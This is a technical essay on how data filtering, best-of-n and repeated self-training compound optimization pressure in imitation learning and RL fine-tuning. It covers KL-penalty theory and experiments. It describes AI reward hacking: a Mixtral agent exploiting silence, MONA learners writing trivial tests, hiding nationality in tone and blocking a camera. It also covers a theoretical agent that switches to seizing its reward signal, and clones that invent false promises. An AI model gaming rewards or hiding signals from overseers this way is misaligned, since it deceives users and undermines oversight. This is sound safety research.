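For a filter that keeps the top fraction q, the average density ratio is 1/q, so the middle term is C₂ divided by the number of attempts kept. For other rules, dividing N by the average density ratio gives the effective sample size, which can be larger or smaller under weighting than under filtering. With 1,000 chats and normally distributed ratings, exponential weighting that raises the average rating as much as keeping the top half has an effective sample size of 529, compared with 500 for the filter. Exponential weighting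 that matches the gain from keeping the top tenth has an effective sample size of only 46, compared with 100 for the filter.

Nguyen and colleagues compared keeping the top tenth of attempts with their weighting rule, which also adjusts for how common each return is. They tested both methods with and without a regularizer that trains the learner to repeat the actions of the best attempts even when asked for a higher return than any in the data. The table gives average scores over nine datasets of simulated movement, with ten training runs each.

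| Learner | All data, unweighted | Weighted | Top tenth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the regularizer | 64.6 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| With the regularizer | 73.1 | 76.5 | 71.8 |

They conclude that hard filtering greatly increases variance, but their results only partly support this. Scores varied more between runs under the filter than under weighting in eight of the nine datasets with the regularizer, but in only three without it. The filter's lower average scores are more consistent evidence that discarding 90 percent of the data hurts performance.

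Plain cloning was less affected. Cloning the top tenth of attempts averaged 74.0, in figures taken from another paper, while the weighted and regularized learner averaged 76.5. The gap was widest on the datasets with the most low-scoring attempts, where cloning scored 59.7 and the other learner scored 67.0.

### Unfamiliar situations

One slip can take a clone into situations unlike any in its training data, and the risk grows with the length of the task. If a clone has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of slipping at least once in a 100-step task. If it never recovers, the first slip affects an average of 37 of the 100 steps, counting the slip itself. As long as the chance of any slip during the task is small, the average number of affected steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

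Filtering can make it harder for the clone to recover from mistakes. A clerk who misreads an order number, notices and apologizes might get a rating of 7, so the top-tenth filter would remove that chat. The clone will still sometimes misread order numbers, but it will have fewer examples of how to correct the mistake. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) calls unseen situations the main challenge for imitation learning and notes that methods designed to correct accumulated errors, such as DAgger, need an expert throughout training. A company with only a fixed set of old chats has no such expert.

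A network's own confidence may not be a reliable warning either. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) cloned experts with networks that predict both an action and how much it should vary. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variation was small near the expert's recorded path and fell almost to zero away from it, which means the network was most confident where it had no data.

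This also distorts a KL penalty that uses the clone as its anchor. For normally distributed actions, the penalty includes the squared distance between the agent's and the clone's average actions, divided by twice the clone's variance. If the clone's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, that part of the penalty grows a hundredfold. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly toward whatever action the clone happens to predict in a situation unlike any in its training data. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

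### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Developers who train language models with a KL penalty measure divergence from a model that imitates people, because they can't calculate the people's own probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) examines whether an agent that stays close to such a model also stays close to the people the model imitates.

With ordinary distances, two points that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. KL divergence doesn't have this property, called the triangle inequality. The proof in the paper uses coins. Suppose that a trusted person's coin never lands heads, an imitator's coin lands heads 1 percent of the time, and an agent's coin is identical to the imitator's. Then

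- KL(person ‖ imitator) is 0.01 nats;
- KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero;
- KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite.

Training an imitator typically makes only the first of these small. In the coin example, the agent behaves no worse than the imitator, but a reward-seeking agent can amplify the imitator's errors. If no clerk would threaten a customer but the clone does so once in a million chats, an agent could threaten customers in 10 percent of its chats with a KL divergence of 1.52 bits from the clone.

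### The theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, this problem hardly shrinks as the imitator sees more data. Their imitator, ξ, predicts by taking a weighted average over every policy that a computer program could carry out. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler policies count more, and ξ then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people.

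The theorem measures simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximizes, E an event that has never happened before, and h the history up to the moment when E first occurs. Let v be any value below the highest expected utility that is then achievable, as estimated by ξ. There is a policy π with expected utility above v for which

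KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

The divergence is in bits and covers everything the agent does from then on. The constant d is the length of a fixed code for searching through policies, and it doesn't depend on the event or the length of the agent's life. The paper divides the right side by log 2, which makes the bound looser than the proof requires. The bound means that after a simple event that has never happened before, some nearly optimal policy is close to the imitator, no matter how safely the people behaved.

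The proof hides an optimizer inside the imitator. Call the right side of the formula Δ.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it.
2. Give every program in the imitator's mixture a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the optimizing policy.
3. Each twin is at most Δ bits longer than its original, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
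4. Until E happens, the twins make the same predictions as the originals, so no amount of data can change this ratio.
5. When E happens, the twins therefore hold a share of at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. Any sequence of actions is at most 2^Δ times as likely under the optimizing policy as under the imitator, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

The last step shows that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. A density cap of 2^Δ would allow the same policy if the developer measured density ratios against the imitator instead of the people.

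More data changes the bound only because more simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. An agent that can wait can imitate people with zero KL divergence until such an event occurs, then use its whole KL budget to switch away from imitation. If Δ were 200 bits and the agent went on to take 10,000 actions, the divergence would average only 0.02 bits per action.

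How much should this worry a developer? The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Near-optimal utility is bad, for example because the agent can get maximal reward only by seizing control of the reward signal.
- The agent is capable enough to find such a policy.
- The developer allows a lifetime KL divergence of at least Δ. The paper gives no numerical value for Δ, and a tight enough limit would still exclude the policy.
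- The product v · ξ(h) has a short description. One can choose v to simplify it, but possibly at the cost of some utility.
- The imitator is as open-minded as ξ, which no computer can run.

The networks that Rudner and colleagues studied seem to violate the last assumption, since they became more certain in unfamiliar situations. That could prevent the switch to an optimizing policy, but it would do so by holding the agent to an arbitrary action. Those networks controlled simulated robots, so the result may not apply to language models, which spread probability over many possible words.

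### An experiment with Mixtral

To test whether a real model also tends not to rule out simple behavior, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had been close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

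The agent consisted of one trainable layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The usual fixed penalty per token either had no effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy or prevented it from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues instead built the agent with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats relative to the unmodified Mixtral. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

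The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. A 20-nat budget also let an agent switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the agents stayed silent only part of the time.

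GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer should therefore track the total KL divergence over an attempt, since the divergence per token can be low even when behavior has changed completely.

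A budget of 10 nats lets an agent settle on behavior the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, so they guess that the agent's behavior was further from that of the people in the data than from the base model's. This is the central claim, but they couldn't measure it. Internet transcripts may contain blank turns because of formatting errors, which would make silence more common in the data than they assume.

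The experiment tests only part of the theory. No unprecedented event occurred, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the link between near-optimal policies and simplicity remains untested. The experiment does show that an agent can redirect a predictive model into a simple pattern for a small, mostly one-time penalty. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

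### Total variation is a worse limit

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitation of the trusted people. If an agent maximizes a flawed utility under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for that utility.

Total variation measures how much probability moves, not where it goes. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy drop the worst 1 percent of attempts, which makes no remaining behavior more than about 1.01 times as likely. It also lets the policy move 1 percent of its probability onto something that people do once in a trillion attempts, or never. A limit on KL divergence would at least rule out moving it onto something people never do.

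### Replies and alternatives

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the Bayesian imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper that proposes this, one commenter objected that such a plan works only until the developer wants something people couldn't do. Another replied that a system that can extrapolate what people would reward can probably also extrapolate what they would normally do. A third doubted this, because it can be easy to recognize that malaria has been cured even if the cure involved steps no person would have taken.

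Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that cause a classifier to fail. Examining an image at several scales has helped defend against these, so the commenter suggested applying the KL penalty both to single tokens and to summaries of whole conversations. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" might be much more unusual than any single blank turn, but the suggestion is untested.

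Caution can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains one to avoid overestimating rewards. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the base model. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, but this approach depends on the reward model remaining pessimistic about outputs unlike those in its training data.

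### What carries over to filtered cloning

The theorem concerns an agent that optimizes against an imitator. A developer who filters human demonstrations selects them before the imitator exists, so the filter can't favor the imitator's errors. A pure imitator still makes errors, but no optimizer searches for the ones that score well. Cohen can therefore warn about KL penalties and still argue, in the paper with Hutter, that pure imitation probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

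Filtering a model's own samples does perform such a search. Suppose the company's clone tells customers about a made-up government compensation scheme in one chat in 10,000. No clerk has ever done this, and customers love it.

| What the company selects | How often the resulting system invents the scheme |
|---|---|
| The top tenth of the clerks' chats, before training the clone | about 1 in 10,000 |
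| The top tenth of the clone's chats, for training a second clone | up to 1 in 1,000 |
| The best of 100 replies from the clone each time | about 1 in 100 |

The first row assumes that the filter doesn't change how the network generalizes. A network trained only on chats that pleased customers may produce new ways of pleasing them, so its errors could lean toward high ratings even though nobody selected those errors. In the other two rows, the density caps of 10 and 100 still hold relative to the clone but don't apply relative to the clerks, who never invented the scheme.

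One mild round of filtering applies far less optimization than the Mixtral experiment did. Keeping the top tenth of samples applies 3.32 bits, while the experiment's smaller budget of 10 nats is 14.4 bits, equivalent to keeping the best sample in 22,000. A developer who repeatedly trains a model on its own best samples could reach that level within a few rounds.

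## How does selection add up from data to training to deployment?

Suppose the company selects by rating at three stages. First, it trains a clone on the top tenth of the clerks' chats. Next, it has the clone answer each complaint four times and trains a second clone on the best answer to each. Finally, it deploys the second clone to draft 16 answers to every complaint and sends only the best one. No single stage looks extreme, but together they can make a behavior 10 × 4 × 16 = 640 times as likely as it was among the clerks.

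The table assumes that each clone reproduces its training data exactly, that no two answers have the same score, and that the company can perfectly predict the rating of an unsent draft. In the last two columns, the behavior always gets the best ratings.

| Stage | Bits from the previous stage | Bits from the clerks | Largest density ratio | False promises | A one-in-a-million behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
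| Clerks | none | 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 in a million |
| Clone the top tenth | 3.32 | 3.32 | 10 | 20% | 10 in a million |
| Train on the best of 4 | 0.92 | 4.24 | 40 | 59% | 40 in a million |
| Send the best of 16 | 2.65 | 7.90 | 640 | over 99.9% | 640 in a million |

The divergences in the second column add up to 6.89 bits, but the final system's divergence from the clerks is 7.90 bits. Let v be an answer's percentile rank among the top tenth, written as a fraction. The best of four answers ranks below v with probability v⁴, and the best of 16 such answers with probability v⁶⁴, so the last two stages together are equivalent to best-of-64. Relative to the clerks, the density ratio at rank v is 640 · v⁶³, and the KL divergence is log 640 − 63/64, which is 5.48 nats or 7.90 bits.

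### Why the stages' divergences don't add up

The final system's density ratio is the product of the ratios from the three stages, so its logarithm is the sum of the three log ratios. The true KL divergence averages all three log ratios over the final system's answers, but a developer who measures each stage against the previous one averages each log ratio over that stage's own answers.

The choice of which answers to average over makes no difference for the top-tenth filter, because every kept chat has the same density ratio. For the best-of-4 stage, the log ratio averages 0.92 bits over that stage's own answers but 1.93 bits over the final answers, which accounts for the whole missing bit. The second average is higher because the last stage mostly sends the kind of answer that the best-of-4 stage had already made much more likely.

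Four rules follow for stages that use the same score.

- The logarithms of density caps add. In the example, 3.32 + 2 + 4 = 9.32 bits, which is an upper limit on the total KL divergence. This rule also holds when the stages use different scores.
- Top-fraction filters add exactly. Keeping the top tenth and then the top quarter of what remains is the same as keeping the top 2.5 percent, and 3.32 + 2 = 5.32 bits.
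- Best-of-m followed by best-of-n is best-of-mn. The formula that Beirami and colleagues give for the exact best-of-n distribution implies the same for the resulting scores when some answers tie.
- Two equal exponential weightings of a normally distributed score cost twice the sum of their separate divergences. Multiplying the weights gives exp(2 · score/β), which has the same effect as halving β. Since the divergence is σ²/(2β²), halving β quadruples it.

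If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and β = 2, each weighting applies 0.72 bits of optimization. Adding the figures for two weightings gives 1.44 bits, but the true total is 2.89 bits. For ten weightings, the sum is 7.2 bits and the true total is 72 bits, if ratings have no upper limit.

Repeated selection is less of a problem with pass/fail scores. If the first filter keeps only passes, a perfect clone always passes, so selecting on the same test again changes nothing. The total selection can't exceed log(1/original pass rate), however many stages use that test.

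### Building the selection into the model

Selection at run time takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a model to produce the selected answers directly, which is a form of distillation. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 (2023) on best-of-n answers. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version developed at Google DeepMind, which trains a model to match the whole best-of-n distribution using only one sample per request.

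Sampling with a large N takes a lot of compute and eventually leads to over-optimization, so Sessa and colleagues use a small N, such as 2, and repeat the process. In each round, the model learns to imitate the best of two samples from an "anchor" model, then becomes the next anchor. If the imitation were perfect in every round, ten rounds would produce best-of-1,024. The final model would be 8.56 bits from the original, but a developer who compared each model only with its current anchor would measure 0.28 bits per round, or 2.79 in total.

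They also show that best-of-N has the same target as reinforcement learning that maximizes the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank, with a KL penalty of β = 1/(N−1). They conjecture that this reward is harder to hack than an ordinary one because it discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. Any such advantage probably shrinks with more rounds. After ten rounds, β has fallen from 1 to 1/1,023, and nearly all the probability is on answers from the top 1 percent of the original distribution.

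### Stages that use different scores

The company might select chats first by rating and then by a supervisor's judgment. For hard filters, the keep fractions still multiply, provided the developer measures each one on the chats that reach that stage. Suppose the first filter keeps the best-rated tenth of chats, and the supervisor approves 80 percent of those but only 25 percent of all chats. The second filter then adds 0.32 bits, rather than the 2 bits you would calculate from the 25 percent figure.

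With exponential weighting, the total depends on how closely the scores agree. If two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the company weights equally strongly by each, then

total KL = (1 + ρ) × the sum of the separate KLs

If the two weightings use identical scores, the total is double the sum of their separate figures. If the scores are unrelated, the total equals the sum. If they are perfect opposites, the second weighting undoes the first and the total is zero. Most measures of quality probably agree to some extent, so adding up the reported figures will usually underestimate the total.

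The cap of 640 stays the same whichever scores the company uses, but fewer behaviors can reach it if the stages use different scores. If all three stages use customer ratings, a false promise that raises ratings becomes more common at every stage. If the second stage checks chats against payment records, the promise becomes more common at the first stage but is then removed from the training data. Using three reward models trained on the same ratings wouldn't filter it out, because all three would reward false promises that customers didn't recognize as false.

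### Repeated selection from a model's own output

Qin and Springenberg describe the ReST family of methods, which repeatedly filter a model's samples and retrain it, as repeated maximization of the lower bound on expected reward. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show the result of such a loop. Their main example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures per request. Users enlarge their favorite, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that may train later models.

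In their analysis, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(reward). The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs exactly. One round can't make any output more than K times as likely. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales, so t rounds produce the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t targets. The effective penalty therefore weakens with every round, without anyone choosing to change it.

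The average of exp(reward) provably rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the loop settles only when all remaining outputs score the same. If the best-scoring outputs had nonzero probability at the start, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. The loop still can't produce outputs that had zero probability at the start, but there is no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make the others. If the best-scoring behavior was one in a million among the clerks, the system ends up doing only that, a shift of 19.9 bits.

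Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 chosen by simulated users, and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, the classes' shares of the images still grew more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

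Using two rewards can prevent collapse onto a single kind of output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random. If the rewards favor clearly different outputs, the model settles on a mixture of the two groups that score best, one under each reward. Each group's share approaches how often its reward is used, and all other outputs still disappear.

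This kind of loop also doesn't require each output to score well on both measures. If the company chose half of its training chats by rating and half by a payment check, the half chosen by rating would still contain false promises. To remove them, the company would have to apply both tests to every chat.

A model's behavior can narrow even when its outputs score equally. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a method that gives a copy of the model one of the model's own correct solutions, then uses the copy to guide the model's other attempts. This guidance favors attempts that resemble the given solution, which is usually a common one, so unusual solutions become rarer.

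In the simplest test, a policy chose among 100 actions, and two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. Self-distillation collapsed onto the group that the base policy slightly favored, however strong the KL penalty was. Reinforcement learning with any KL penalty kept both groups. An ideal pass/fail filter would also preserve the original proportions among passing attempts, so self-distillation adds selection among those attempts that the pass rate doesn't measure.

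### Mixing in human data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes adding real data at each iteration as one effective way to stabilize such loops. How much is enough depends on how strongly the developer selects. Suppose a share c of the training data consists of selected outputs and the rest comes from the original distribution. If M is the largest density ratio after one round, the largest possible ratio after the next is

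(1 − c) + c · K · M

When c is below 1/K, repeated rounds can't push the ratio above a cap of (1 − c)/(1 − cK). Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this cap. With K = 4, the cap is 1.5 for a selected share c of 10 percent and 4 for a share of 20 percent. At 25 percent or more, the formula gives no limit.

The average reward still rises above its starting level when the loop mixes real data with selected samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, a mix of two-thirds real and one-third selected images kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward rose before leveling off. The theorem covers that mix only if the simulated users chose between two images at a time, so a loop can be stable without the theorem's guarantee.

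Marks suggested a similar safeguard for agents in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. In online generative modeling, a model first learns from people's attempts and the rewards they received. It then acts in its environment, aiming for a high reward, and its own attempts are added to the training data. Without this second phase, he argues, the agent can't do much better than the best people. But he warns that if the phase lasts long enough, the agent could learn to treat deception or reward hacking as both normal and rewarding. One simple remedy he proposes is to keep a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from humans.

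Marks also expects novel behavior to spread slowly. Even if the agent discovers a deceptive strategy that earns a very high reward, the strategy will look unusual compared with the training data, and many rounds may pass before it becomes common. That would give people time to notice it and give negative feedback.

Suppose a harmful behavior appears in one in a million human attempts and always earns the highest reward. In each round, the agent produces attempts from the top 5 percent of its current distribution, in line with the version Marks prefers, and these replace its earlier attempts in the data. The table uses the addition rules to give a rough estimate of how common the behavior becomes in the training data.

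| Round | No human data | Half human data | 96% human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 in a million | 10.5 in a million | 1.8 in a million |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.9 in a million |
| 4 | 16% | 1.1% | 3.2 in a million |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 3.8 in a million |

Keeping half the data human delays the behavior by only about a round and limits it to half of the data. To keep it rare indefinitely, the developer would need more than 95 percent human data, because selecting the top 5 percent can make a behavior 20 times as likely each round. The deployed agent would also aim for the top 5 percent, so it could show the behavior at up to 20 times the rate in the table.

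The calculation supports Marks's view only in part. The behavior stays rare for several rounds but grows about tenfold in each, so people have only a short time in which they could easily notice it and still intervene. If half the data were human, a reviewer who read 100 attempts from the third round's data would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing the behavior. Three rounds later, it would make up half the data.

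Real training could be slower, because a network may barely learn from a few unusual examples and the developer may keep old attempts in the data. It could also be faster. Marks notes that undesirable behavior may differ only slightly from desirable behavior, in which case it could appear suddenly.

### What developers report

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard way to train language-model agents, and an experiment in *daVinci-Agency* (2026) suggests why. GLM-4.6 was fine-tuned on 1,181 attempts, either with or without rejection sampling. Its average benchmark score fell from 0.405 to 0.205 without rejection sampling and rose slightly, to 0.421, with it. Most of the benefit of rejection sampling therefore came from preventing this drop.

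Several recent reports give enough figures to estimate how strongly the developers selected.

- *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains agents to carry out statistical tests. Its developers collected 4,611 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept 3,851, requiring among other things that the agent reach the correct decision.
- *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains two models to answer questions about weather, using their own successful attempts. An attempt must earn full credit and use the required tool.
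- *Marathoner* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on attempts by Kimi K3, which worked on 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. The developers kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every test.
- *HyperEyes* (2026) trains agents to search with text and images. Its developers started with 271,000 queries and ended with 30,000 attempts, after keeping only the shortest success for each query and then filtering for quality.

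| System | Share of attempts kept | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher-R1 | 83.5% | 0.26 |
| Zephyrus-R1, 27 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.86 |
| Zephyrus-R1, 4 billion parameters | 31.7% | 1.66 |
| Marathoner | about 25.7% | about 1.96 |
| HyperEyes | at most about 11% | at least 3.2 |

The Marathoner estimate assumes one attempt per task in each program. The Zephyrus-R1 figures are too low because they leave out a later step, in which the developers kept at most two attempts per question and preferred those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter answers. For all these systems, selection on hard tasks can be much stronger than the table shows.

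By this measure, most of the filters are milder than the company's top-tenth filter, but several developers select on several scores in a single stage. *SlimSearcher* (2026) runs each query four times, drops queries where all four attempts succeed or all four fail, and keeps the most efficient correct attempt for each remaining query. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) draws five attempts per task from Claude Opus 4.6, discards those with wrong answers, and uses a second model to judge the reasoning and tool use of the rest. This left 36,592 attempts.

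*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further by selecting while the agent works. At each step, the agent proposes N actions and a judge picks the most promising one. The developers then keep the attempt only if it passes the final test. With four proposals per step, 50 steps could apply up to 46 bits before the final test, far more than any row in the table. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* also selects steps, but only after the attempt ends, so that a model can learn from the good parts of failed attempts. In a manual check of 20 attempts, at most 24 percent of the steps in the unsuccessful ones were mistakes.

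Larger pipelines alternate filtering with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a model for robots and other physical agents, then drew four solutions per query from it. It filtered these solutions with the same reward, a second model's judgment of the reasoning, and a preference for queries whose solutions agreed. It then trained a fresh copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning on the roughly one million remaining examples, and applied reinforcement learning again.

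The developers restarted from the earlier copy to avoid inheriting the narrow behavior that reinforcement learning had produced. Restarting discards the old parameters but doesn't undo the selection, because the examples come from a model that had already learned to maximize the reward. Counting selection only from the four samples per query would miss all the selection that came before them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training sequence in which the total amount of selection is even harder to calculate. Its developers train separate specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distill them into one model. For tasks without an automatic check, the model judges its own attempts, and training improves both its answers and its judging. Because the scoring changes along with the policy, the total can't be calculated from the keep fraction alone.

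The same problem affects the smaller projects. Fisher-R1, Marathoner and OpenSearch-VL start from attempts by other companies' models, so their base distribution isn't human behavior. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* notes that models often train on one another's outputs, whereas earlier analyses covered only a single model learning from itself. If the teacher's developers had already selected for correct answers, filtering the student's training data for correct answers continues the same optimization, and the 0.26 bits for Fisher-R1 measure only the last step of it.

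The figures in the table cover only training data. If a developer deployed one of these models, drew 16 answers to each request and returned the best, the density cap would rise by another factor of 16, but the keep rate in the training report would not change.

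## Can bad demonstrators be removed without selecting on outcomes?

Keeping every demonstration can make a clone worse. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. The developers of the robot model OpenVLA sharply reduced DROID's weight in training because it hurt performance. The company has a similar problem if some of its clerks are careless, untrained or dishonest.

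Any removal shifts the distribution. If the company keeps a share q of its chats, for whatever reason, a behavior can become up to 1/q times as common in the data. The reason for the removal determines which behaviors get close to that limit. Filtering on ratings favors everything that raises ratings, including tricks nobody at the company has thought of. A spelling filter, by contrast, changes the rate of false promises only if good spellers make them more or less often than poor spellers do.

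One way to tell the two kinds of filter apart is to shuffle the ratings among the chats and rerun the filter. If it keeps the same chats, it didn't use the ratings.

| Method | Information it uses | What it makes more common | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome filter | Results | Whatever raises the score | Favors luck and gaming |
| Conduct review | The steps taken | Whatever reviewers approve of | Reviewers reward what looks good |
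| Expertise estimation | Who did what | Whatever demonstrators agree on | Removes rare competence |
| Exclusion in advance | Facts about each person | The habits of those who qualify | Credentials may reflect past results |
| Asking for help | Uncertainty about the demonstrator | The habits of whoever helps | Copies common misconduct |

### Judging conduct instead of results

The simplest conduct filter is a rule, such as dropping every chat with a false promise of a refund. In the earlier example, a reviewer could recognize 16 blunt promises but not 4 vague ones. If the company applies the rule to all 1,000 chats and ignores the ratings, it keeps 984, and the share with vague promises rises only from 0.40 to 0.41 percent. When it reviewed just the 100 best-rated chats, that share rose to 3.3 percent. The reviewer can't recognize vague promises in either case, so the much larger increase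 came from selecting on ratings.

Reviewers who grade quality influence the dataset more than reviewers who check a rule. Suppose four of 1,000 chats contain vague promises, and reviewers keep the 500 chats that read best. If all four pass because they sound reassuring, the rate of vague promises doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, even though nobody looked at a rating.

Does it matter whether a reviewer judges a step before or after seeing how things turned out? Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this with reinforcement learners. An ordinary learner credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an action gets credit only for

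immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

The learner can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. In three environments, both kinds of learner received the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

| Task | What the ordinary learner did | What the MONA learner did |
|---|---|---|
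| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very simple tests that a bad program could pass | Earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with one block and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

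The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten training runs per method for the programs and five for the loans. In the loan data, cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality always did. The MONA learner scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the ordinary learner scored higher. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply and the MONA learner's did not.

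The overseer in these tasks was far from perfect. It ignored how thoroughly the tests covered the problem, and in the loan task it checked only for mentions of nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded those mentions and got much the same results. The protection therefore came mostly from cutting the link to later rewards.

This protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the actual result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The learner soon found a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality. The researchers expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without reporting it.

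They didn't test filtered demonstrations, but the company could copy the design. A reviewer would see the chat up to a given reply, without the customer's response or the rating, and judge whether the reply was likely to help. The company would then clone the approved replies. It could instead add up a reviewer's scores over each whole chat and keep the best chats. That would be closer to the ordinary learner, which also had step-by-step scores, because a reply could then benefit from later scores that it helped produce.

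Judging replies one at a time also has a drawback. Selection adds up over steps, as it does with a filter on estimated values, but it favors whatever the reviewers understand and like.

MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step. A model can write a program that lists the expected test answers, and a clerk can make a false promise in one reply. A learner still has an incentive to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

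The company can still check chats against its payment records, because what they show doesn't depend on how the customer felt.

### Estimating expertise from agreement

If nobody can review the chats, the company could compare the clerks with one another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED that uses only the actions and the identity of the person who took them. It assumes that everyone imperfectly follows one good policy. When there are a fixed number of possible actions, the model of each person is

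probability of an action = ρ · (probability under the shared policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Here ρ is the person's expertise, which ranges from 0 for random behavior to 1 for a perfect match. The method fits the shared policy and everyone's expertise together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. If every ρ equals 1, it reduces to behavior cloning.

This works well when mistakes are random, because random mistakes don't follow a common pattern. In a simulated task with moving obstacles, one demonstrator in ten was competent and the others acted almost at random. Plain cloning earned an average reward of 0.18, compared with 0.91 for ILEED. But with ten competent demonstrators, ILEED still earned 0.94, compared with 0.63 for plain cloning, so part of its advantage doesn't come from identifying bad demonstrators.

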